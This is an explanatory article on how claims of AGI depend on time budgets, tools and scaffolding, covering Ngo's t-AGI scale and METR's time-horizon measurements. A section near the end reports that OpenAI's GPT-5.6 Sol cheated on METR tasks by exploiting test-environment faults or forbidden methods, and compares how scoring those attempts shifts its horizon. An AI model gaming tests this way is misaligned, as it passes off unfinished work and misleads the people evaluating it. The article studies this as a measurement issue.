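# Defining AGI by time budget, tool access and self-built scaffolding

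## What a claim of AGI leaves unstated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the broad mental abilities of a person, rather than one that does a single job such as playing chess or recognising faces. Definitions of AGI nearly always compare the machine with people, but few specify how long it may work, how much it may spend or which aids it may use, and these conditions can decide whether it qualifies. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest system, on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one set of software around it and 99.9% with another (98.6% with the same reasoning effort setting as in the first case).

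### Where the term came from

In the 1990s much AI research aimed at single tasks. Chess was the most prominent, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That year Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase around 2002, when his colleagues Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about AI at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble. The two editors used Legg's phrase instead, and Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race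 to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the term as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal.

Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He pictured them with direct access to fast processors, databases and even robotic workshops. His idea therefore included tools from the start, but he set no limit on them or on cost. The missing limits did not matter in 1997. Deep Blue could not have run a mine or planned a battle even with a month and every database in the world, so it failed under any conditions. The limits began to matter when machines became capable enough to meet the definition under some conditions but not others.

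Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that machines met some older definitions of AGI years ago but still lack faculties that other definitions require. Some of this disagreement is about ability rather than conditions. Goertzel, for example, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet, or use vast computing power to answer the simplest question. His objection is about the resources the machine uses, so someone whose definition sets no limit on them could accept all his facts and still call the machine AGI.

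### Models, scaffolds and agents

A *model* is the trained neural network by itself. Most models discussed here are large language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a model alone answers one prompt and stops, and has no memory from one call to the next.

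Models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. The model can't use anything outside the window, including its own earlier work. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This uses tokens but often improves the answer on hard problems. Astra's two runs differed partly in whether the surrounding software kept the model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next.

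A *tool* is an outside resource that the model can call on, such as a search engine, a file store or a code interpreter (a program that runs other programs). The model writes a request in a fixed format, and software called the *scaffold* passes it to the tool and returns the result to the context window. The scaffold also holds the standing instructions, calls the model in a loop, and controls what stays in the context window and when the loop stops. A model together with a scaffold that lets it act over many steps is an *agent*. A bare model asked to repair a faulty program will suggest a correction once, while an agent can open the files, make the change, run the program, read the error message and try again.

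"Harness" is another word for the scaffold, common in the names of test setups. Hugging Face prefers to use "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the running loop, but acknowledges that several products use "harness" for everything except the model. The distinction seldom matters when reading a test score, because a change to either part can change the score.

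An agent framework, a kit from which programmers build agents, is easy to confuse with a scaffold. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) distinguishes them with a four-part test. To count as a harness, software must do four things while a task is under way: run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools that can change something outside it; choose what enters and leaves the context according to the task; and impose at least one check or limit that works whether or not the model cooperates. A framework such as CrewAI or LangGraph offers roles and patterns for combining agents, but does none of these things until somebody builds an agent with it. The test is stricter than common usage. A wrapper that only cuts off the oldest text when the context window fills up would fail it, but it still affects a score, so "scaffold" is more useful in the looser sense.

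An evaluation harness, the software that administers and marks a test, can also be mistaken for a scaffold. Both run in a loop, but as de Macedo points out, the harness goes from one task to the next and collects marks, while the scaffold goes from one step to the next within a single task. In practice the two can overlap. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists supplying instructions and tools among an evaluation harness's jobs. ARC Prize's Standard harness affects what the model can remember from one move to the next, so to that extent it is a scaffold. Anthropic also notes that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and its scaffold together.

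A *benchmark*, finally, is a fixed collection of tasks with a common scoring rule, which allows testers to compare one system with another.

### A complete claim, with blanks

With these words in hand, a claim about what an AI system can do looks like this when nothing is missing:

> System S succeeds at rate p on tasks D, compared with people H, within time and cost B, using tools T and scaffold F.

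*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examines the design of many existing tests and identifies much the same parts: the task, the identity of the system, the settings, tools and budget under which it runs, the measure of success and the baseline for comparison. It does not list the scaffold separately, but the scaffold deserves its own entry because changing it alone can change a score so much.

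*The system, S.* A claim of AGI means little unless it identifies the system. A product name such as ChatGPT is not enough, because it has covered many different models, some of them much weaker than others on sale at the same time. It also matters whether S is a model or an agent. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates AI systems by matching their abilities to the demands of jobs. It cautions that its profiles describe models in isolation, while the systems in use increasingly have memory, planning software and tools that make up for a model's weaknesses.

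*The success rate, p.* A claim that an agent can do a task leaves open how often it succeeds and how many attempts it is allowed. Anthropic describes two measures: the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, these are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will get at least one of three attempts right about 98% of the time, and all three right about 42% of the time. The first measure suits a task where somebody can check the results and keep the good one, while the second suits a customer who needs the agent to work every day.

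*The tasks, D.* A system that succeeds at one set of tasks may fail at another, just as someone who drives faultlessly round an empty car park may be unable to cross Paris at rush hour. The range of tasks expected of AGI has shifted over the years. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Mitchell told Scientific American that when robots kept struggling with physical objects, common definitions of AGI narrowed to mental tasks, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Breadth is also separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else, while Musser notes that the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

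*The people, H.* A claim that a system outperforms people depends on which people it is compared with. For its puzzle games, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. This is a stricter standard than the median of everyone who tried, because it excludes people who gave up.

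A claim of AGI may not state how much time or money the system needs. Most educated adults could write a decent essay on the causes of the First World War in a month, but far fewer could in an hour. Similarly, a plumber who charges $10,000 to stop a dripping tap can do the job, but is not worth hiring at that price. A time limit alone is a poor guide for machines, because an hour's work by a thousand copies of a model is not comparable to an hour of one person's work. Testers therefore often limit tokens or money as well.

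*The tools, T.* Whether an exam should allow books depends on what the examiner wants to know, and this applies to people as much as to machines. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), which deals with people who learn and work with AI, recommends stating the task, the criteria for success, the permitted help and the timing whenever somebody has to demonstrate an ability. It accepts aids such as calculators and reference books as long as they leave the reasoning under assessment to the person.

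The *scaffold*, F, keeps notes on a model's earlier work and selects which of them the model sees. The model doesn't otherwise remember that work, so how much it gets done depends heavily on the notes and on who decides what goes into them. The model's developer, an outside tester or the system itself may have built the scaffold.

The sentence also has no letter for human help, because tests of software often rule it out. Such help is harder to ignore in robotics. For example, a robot is not folding laundry on its own if an engineer steps in every ten minutes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says that claims about robots should specify human assistance along with capabilities, operating conditions and costs.

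The success rate, the tasks and the people set the *AGI threshold*, the level of performance at which a system would count as AGI. Time, computing, money, attempts, tools and scaffold are the *test conditions*. Most well-known definitions describe the threshold, often loosely, but leave the test conditions open. ARC Prize's definition is a partial exception because it requires a system that can acquire any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can", which puts some limit on resources.

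### One claim, three verdicts

Suppose a company announces that its model, Corvus, prepares tax returns as well as a qualified accountant. Three testers each check the claim on the same 100 returns. All the figures are invented.

| | First tester | Second tester | Third tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvus: limit per return | One day, $300 | Ten minutes, $1 | Ten minutes, $1 |
| Corvus: tools | Tax software, search of the tax code | None | None |
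| Corvus: scaffold | Stores figures, rechecks totals | One question, one answer | One question, one answer |
| Accountants: conditions | One day, tax software | One day, tax software | Ten minutes, no software |
| Returns correct, Corvus | 94 | 58 | 58 |
| Returns correct, accountants | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No | Yes |

All three tests use the same model, tasks and accountants, and none involves cheating. A firm deciding whether to use Corvus would want the first test, if it would pay $300 a return. A researcher who wants to know how much tax law the network itself has absorbed would get more from the third. The second is the least informative because it removes the model's aids but not the accountants'. Real tests can also give the model aids that people lack. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code, but cautioned against comparing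 that result directly with the human results, since its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

A claim of AGI is harder to check than the claim about Corvus because it covers much of the mental work people do. A limit of ten minutes and one dollar might be generous for preparing a tax return but far too low for designing a bridge, so no single limit suits every task.

### How often the conditions go missing

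Even in research papers, authors often leave out the conditions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before answering. Among the papers on such models whose full text the study could analyse, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the particular model. *Frontier Lag* also cites a smaller audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% gave the model's version but only 6.3% said whether it had access to the web.

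Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's abilities that omits such settings is only a claim about one testing configuration. To show how small handicaps could add up, they suppose that nine separate conditions each cut performance to 95% of what it might have been. If the effects multiply, 63% remains; at 90% each, 39% remains. This calculation assumes that the conditions act independently, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that in real use one can make up for another. They also did not rerun any of the tests they audited, so they cannot tell how many of the published conclusions would change under better conditions.

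Comparing scores from different setups can also make a system look better than it is. When Astra came out, many reports compared its higher score with that of an older OpenAI model run in the plainer setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the difference. When both models used the same setup, Astra was still far ahead, but the gap was much smaller than reported.

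## Defining AGI by the time a human expert would need

One way to add a time limit to a definition of AGI is to apply it to the human experts rather than the machine. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, took this approach in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) because a yes-or-no definition seemed less and less useful as machines came closer to meeting it. Ngo calls a system a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it "beats most human ..." to do them. Since t can be any length of time, this definition creates a scale rather than a single threshold, and Ngo gives examples for six points on it.

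| t | Tasks at which the system would need to beat experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures, spotting ungrammatical sentences, knowing what happens if you push a string |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video, common-sense reasoning, looking up facts, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, diagnosing patients, legal opinions, therapy, online errands, learning the rules of a new game |
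| 1 day | Insightful essays, business negotiations, new apps, scientific experiments, reviews of scientific papers, mastering unfamiliar software |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, becoming proficient in a new field, writing an operating system, scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The t in a claim of AGI limits only the experts' time. Ngo explains in the discussion below the post that the machine may take any amount of time. He also sets aside how much computing power it uses, because he expects the hard part to be doing a task at all, and thinks a machine that can do it will almost always need a negligible share of the world's computing power.

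Ngo adds a second number to describe machines that outdo groups of people. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo everyone alive working together for a year. One reader objected that nobody could run this comparison, because nobody could get eight billion people to collaborate. Smaller groups are easier to test. For example, a company could compare a machine with five engineers working for a week. The new definition is stricter even when n is 1, because Ngo writes "any group" here but only "most human experts" in the original definition, so a (t,1)-AGI would have to beat the best person alive.

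### Why a year might be enough

Some projects take people much longer than a year, yet Ngo's scale stops there. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Longer tasks demand more coherence, the ability to keep many steps directed at one goal, so machines will tend to master short tasks before long ones.
2. Projects that take longer than a year almost always split into shorter parts, and people can do each part without knowing everything about the whole.
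3. A machine that beats experts at tasks of up to a year can therefore beat them at longer projects too, one part at a time.

Ngo's example of a project that splits is the proof of Fermat's last theorem, although he accepts that knowing the whole often helps.

### Whether longer tasks need more coherence

Ngo expects long tasks to be hard for machines partly because people still struggle to stay coherent over long periods, even though evolution presumably favoured those who could. One reader replied that evolution has had only about 50,000 years to adapt people to long, abstract projects, so our trouble with them is poor evidence that they are hard for machines. Ngo also argues that the longer a language model works, the further it strays from the situations in its training data, and that practice on long tasks uses more computing and calendar time, which leaves developers with fewer examples.

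A machine might also fail at long tasks simply because they give it more chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of finishing without an error drops to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue from this compounding that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge a task required, so that only the execution could go wrong. A model erred more often once its context contained its own earlier errors, so the mistakes were not independent. Larger models had the same weakness, but letting a model think before it answered reduced it. These results support Ngo's premise but suggest that developers can partly fix the problem.

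Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simpler account, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. If that is right, a long task is a chain of short ones and requires no special ability to stay coherent. Ord later concluded instead that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

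*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates across a collection of tasks cannot settle this, because the tasks differ. Suppose an agent's half-life is ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate will be about 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The curve drops steeply and then flattens, as if the agent became less likely to fail the longer it worked, although the failure rate is constant within each kind of task. The finding that success falls with task length is well supported, but loss of coherence is only one possible reason for it.

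Task length also leaves out some of what makes a task hard. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan (2026) interviewed Rein, who works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Filan pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so about as fast as others multiply 67 by 34. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models were solving Olympiad mathematics problems while still failing at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. He hopes that task length comes closer to measuring whatever they lacked, perhaps the ability to carry out many actions in a row.

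### Long tasks and merely large ones

A task can take a person many hours without requiring much coherence. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives the example of a test with 10,000 easy arithmetic problems. It would take one person 83 hours, but it consists of 10,000 separate half-minute tasks. Counting the horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, while 300 people with a page each could finish in a minute. Debugging one failing test might take only an hour, but extra people hardly help, because each action depends on what the last one revealed.

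Cotra thinks longer projects are easier to divide. A simple browser game, which takes about a day, divides badly because its logic and graphics keep affecting each other. A month-long project divides fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always does. On this view, very few tasks are truly a year long. A possible exception is a mathematician who spends a year stuck on one conjecture before breaking through.

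Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham suggests measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need rather than the hours one person would need. Ngo's notation can express the same idea through n, the number of people. A machine that beats one reader at counting horses may lose badly to 300 readers, so n matters much more for that task than for the failing test.

If long projects are made up of shorter ones, even a year may be more than Ngo's argument needs. Cotra considers whether agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size if some agents assigned work to others. She doubts this would fully work. People benefit from a sense of the whole project that task lists don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that sense might take two months, which is too long for an agent limited to 80-hour tasks. METR (2026)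 adds that most months-long human work involves collaboration, while its own test tasks are all self-contained, so an agent that does well on long test tasks might still collaborate poorly.

### Two tasks that each take a month

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the kind of work a person does matters more than how long it takes. He compares two tasks that would each take a month, summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In 2023 he expected language models to manage the summary soon, but thought they would never be able to do the lidar research without new kinds of algorithm.

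Byrnes had done such research on an unusual design. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had a web of new concepts, and if someone suggested a less powerful laser, he could immediately list the consequences. The answer took a second but depended on what he had already learned. A chess grandmaster's one-second judgement depends on years of practice in the same way, so t can be short even when the human needed a great deal of preparation.

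In reply, Ngo separates doing the research from answering questions about it afterwards. Doing the research requires a one-month AGI, as his definition implies. He argues that quizzing a machine on one expert's recent project is an unfair comparison, because the questions suit that expert so closely. He also doubts that the summary is as easy as Byrnes supposes. A machine may soon write a passable one, but it would be much longer before a machine could beat what a typical expert could write in a month, since the expert would also explore how the book's ideas connect. Ngo grants that machines will not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, and claims only that they will do so closer together than people would otherwise expect. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it makes t less informative, because an employer could no longer tell from the label "one-month AGI" whether the machine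 can do a particular month's work.

### Skills that take years to learn

Another reader objected that a one-year AGI wouldn't necessarily beat people at everything, because learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year. Ngo's time limit doesn't include the experts' training. A machine could therefore match experts in every existing profession and still be unable to learn a new one, in which case people would keep an economic role as new professions appeared. Splitting up the work doesn't obviously help, because each year of training builds on the earlier ones.

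Researchers disagree about how serious this gap is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack of continual learning, or learning after training, a "huge huge problem" for language models, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said there was evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. One modest option is for a model to keep written notes and read them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects this to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Notes help only if the model can tell when they matter, however, and the same piece describes how Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored.

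### What "most" leaves open

Ngo gives no figure for "most tasks" or "most experts". If both mean just over half, a system could qualify while losing to every expert on 49% of tasks, and to nearly half the experts on the others. The result also depends on what counts as one task. Diagnosing patients could count as one task or as a thousand, one for each disease, and splitting it up would give medicine more weight.

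The choice of experts also affects t. Rein describes a short data-processing script that takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes but might take a junior one 15 to 30. He looks for people with a reasonable amount of relevant expertise and rules out people picked at random, who would not normally do such work. Ngo doubts that the exact standard matters much. A factor of five or ten is small on a scale that runs from a second to a year, but it could decide whether a particular system counts as a one-hour AGI.

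### A system with poor eyesight

Suppose a system beats experts at one-month software projects but loses to them at a five-minute visual task, such as finding a fault in a crowded wiring diagram. For which t is it a t-AGI?

The system can lose some five-minute tasks and still be a five-minute AGI, because it only has to win more than half of them. If it loses only the tasks that need good eyesight, and those make up 30 of 100, it wins 70 and qualifies. If the tester draws the list from work with images and screens, so that 60 tasks need good eyesight, it wins only 40 and fails. Skill at software alone isn't enough to make it a one-month AGI either. If software makes up 20 of 100 one-month tasks, the system must also win at least 31 others, such as founding a company or supervising a large project.

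The system might therefore qualify at one month and fail at five minutes, so no single t would describe it. Ngo's wording, read literally, would rule this out, because the collection of tasks stays the same and only the experts' time varies. Extra time shouldn't make an expert worse, so a system that beats experts who have a month would also beat experts who have five minutes. But no expert can write an essay in one second, so on this reading almost any essay would win at t = 1 second. The lists in Ngo's post avoid that problem by matching the tasks to the time. In the discussion below the post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses t more strictly, for systems that can do "pretty much all" relevant intellectual tasks of that length or less. By that standard, poor vision would keep the system below five minutes, however good its software.

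The example exaggerates only a little. METR reports that the length of task at which AI agents succeed half the time is 40 to 100 times shorter for visual work on a computer than for software work. For a system this uneven, a separate t for each kind of work would be more useful than a single overall t.

### How Ngo's predictions turned out

Ngo also made predictions for the end of 2025, each with more than 50% confidence. One was that AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. This was almost certainly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person around five hours. Dividing that time by METR's factor of 40 to 100 gives roughly three to seven minutes for visual computer work. The estimate is crude, but a model that fails half the time at such tasks does not beat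 everyone at all of them. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* at one point gave the prediction a 25% chance.

Ngo's prediction about software was more accurate. He expected AI to design, code and distribute all but the most complex apps by itself. By February 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), each of which would take a person weeks or months. Both jobs came with very precise specifications, so they are good evidence about coding but weak evidence about design or distribution.

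Ngo also predicted that AI would do better than most peer reviewers. Traders on the market *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* put the chance at 73%, but its creator planned to settle it by asking Ngo, so that figure partly reflects guesses about his opinion. His predictions of "publishable" books and coherent five-minute films are harder to score because he didn't say who would judge them.

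Ngo expected the best people to stay ahead of AI in areas including scientific breakthroughs and plans that run over several days. Opus 4.5's five hours fit the second expectation, at least for software. Ngo's mixed record compares well with others from the period. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which does not cover Ngo's list, found that most of the forecasts it checked had overestimated progress, though Taylor notes that people who expect little progress are less likely to publish a forecast.

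His guess about speed was close. In the discussion he suggested, as a very rough figure, that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double about every five and a half months. On software tasks, METR measured a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about four months counting from 2024. Kokotajlo had predicted this kind of acceleration because he expected AI to speed up AI research and skill at medium-length tasks to carry over to long ones.

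How far t had risen is less clear. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from becoming one-hour AGIs. *What is the t-AGI framework?* rated the systems of mid-2025 as one-minute AGIs, close to becoming one-hour AGIs. In September 2025, Rein estimated that the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take people two hours. This is compatible with the mid-2025 rating because Rein's estimate comes mostly from software and related technical work, while a t-AGI must beat most experts across most kinds of mental work.

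## How time horizons are measured and what moves them

The two hours in Rein's estimate and the five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 are both *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since applied it to more than 30 models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) credits Ngo with the idea of expressing AI's abilities in human time. An agent only has to meet a fixed standard on tasks that took experts that long, whereas a t-AGI has to beat the experts.

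### Timing people and testing agents

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one. The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST has 97 software tasks that take people a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench has seven machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. The other 66 tasks are single steps in a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds.

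| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the file of commands from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact in Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster |

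METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one very slow person raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours rather than two and a half. Failed attempts don't count, although people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. Where METR has no reliable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate.

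These times could be too short or too long. METR pays its testers $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that, by METR's own account, this pushes the estimates towards a lower bound. But the testers are new to each task, while most professionals know the project they are working on, so the times could also be too long. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make some repairs to METR's own software as the people who maintain it. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An hour on METR's scale is therefore closer to an hour of work by a newcomer than by an established employee.

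METR then gives agents the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff choose a scaffold for each model on a small practice set, then start six independent runs on every task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. Some tasks produce a score rather than a right or wrong answer, so METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

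Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

> P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h50 − ln t)))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h50 is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h50, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Written as odds, the formula is P/(1 − P) = (h50/t)^b. If b is 1, a task twice as long as the horizon has odds of one to two, or a 33% chance of success. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the result.

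The logistic curve is a convenient choice and doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one of a different shape. The two curves ranked the models similarly. The paper recommends treating the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the people, tasks and mix of attempts included.

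### How reliable the agent has to be

The two published horizons determine the whole curve. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so b = ln 4 / ln(h50/h80). tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These give b = 1.386/1.701, or about 0.81. The formula then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task, 26% on an eight-hour task and 9% on a 40-hour task.

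The same curve shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate goes up. METR published the first two figures in the table, and the others follow from the formula.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |

If an AGI threshold required an agent to do one-hour tasks, GPT-5 would meet it on METR's tasks at a 50% success rate but not at 80%. A 50% success rate is enough only where somebody can easily check the results.

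The choice of success rate also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, so GPT-5's horizon was about 49% longer at 50% success and 25% longer at 80%. The choice matters less for trends over a longer period. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled almost equally fast, every 204 days compared with 207.

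METR does not report a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also matter much more. If two in every hundred tasks had a marking program that rejected correct answers, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon, while its 50% horizon would hardly change. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but this is an inference from the 50% and 80% figures.

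The success rate at a model's 50% horizon is an average, and the model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help less than the average suggests. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But if GPT-5 can never complete a third of the tasks, even unlimited attempts would only raise its success rate to about 67%.

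### Changing the tasks

In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, which raised or lowered the measured horizons of models that had not changed. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from 2023 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and attributes the rest of the change mostly to chance. METR also switched to different testing software at the same time, which had a smaller effect. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old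 estimates for the earliest models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that the two versions share 155 tasks, which makes them less independent than they look.

The revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals for the best models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12, with a central estimate of a little over five. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

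Better models soon became too capable for even the longer suite to measure precisely. Planned Obsolescence gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent passes nearly every task, few tasks are long enough to show where its success rate would fall to 50%, so one or two results can change the estimate substantially. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do.

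### Counting attempts that cheated

Even with the tasks and human times fixed, a horizon depends on what counts as a success. This made an enormous difference when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. There are three ways to treat these attempts:

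| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

These estimates come to about a day and a half, nearly two weeks and almost seven weeks of working time. Kwa and colleagues treat a month as 167 working hours, so Sol would pass a one-month threshold if cheating counted as success and fall far short of it if cheating counted as failure.

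None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a shortcut as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure understates the agent's ability if it could have solved the problem without the shortcut. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

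The usual rule makes most sense for someone who wants to know what the agent will deliver, since a customer can't use a solution that passes the marking program without doing the task. It may be too strict for someone worried about the most a model could do. METR adds that the wording of the task and the scaffold's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the 11.3 hours may reflect the instructions rather than the model. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

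### Errors in the human times

METR's formula assumes that each task's human time is known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. Random uncertainty about the times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours, before counting other uncertainty.

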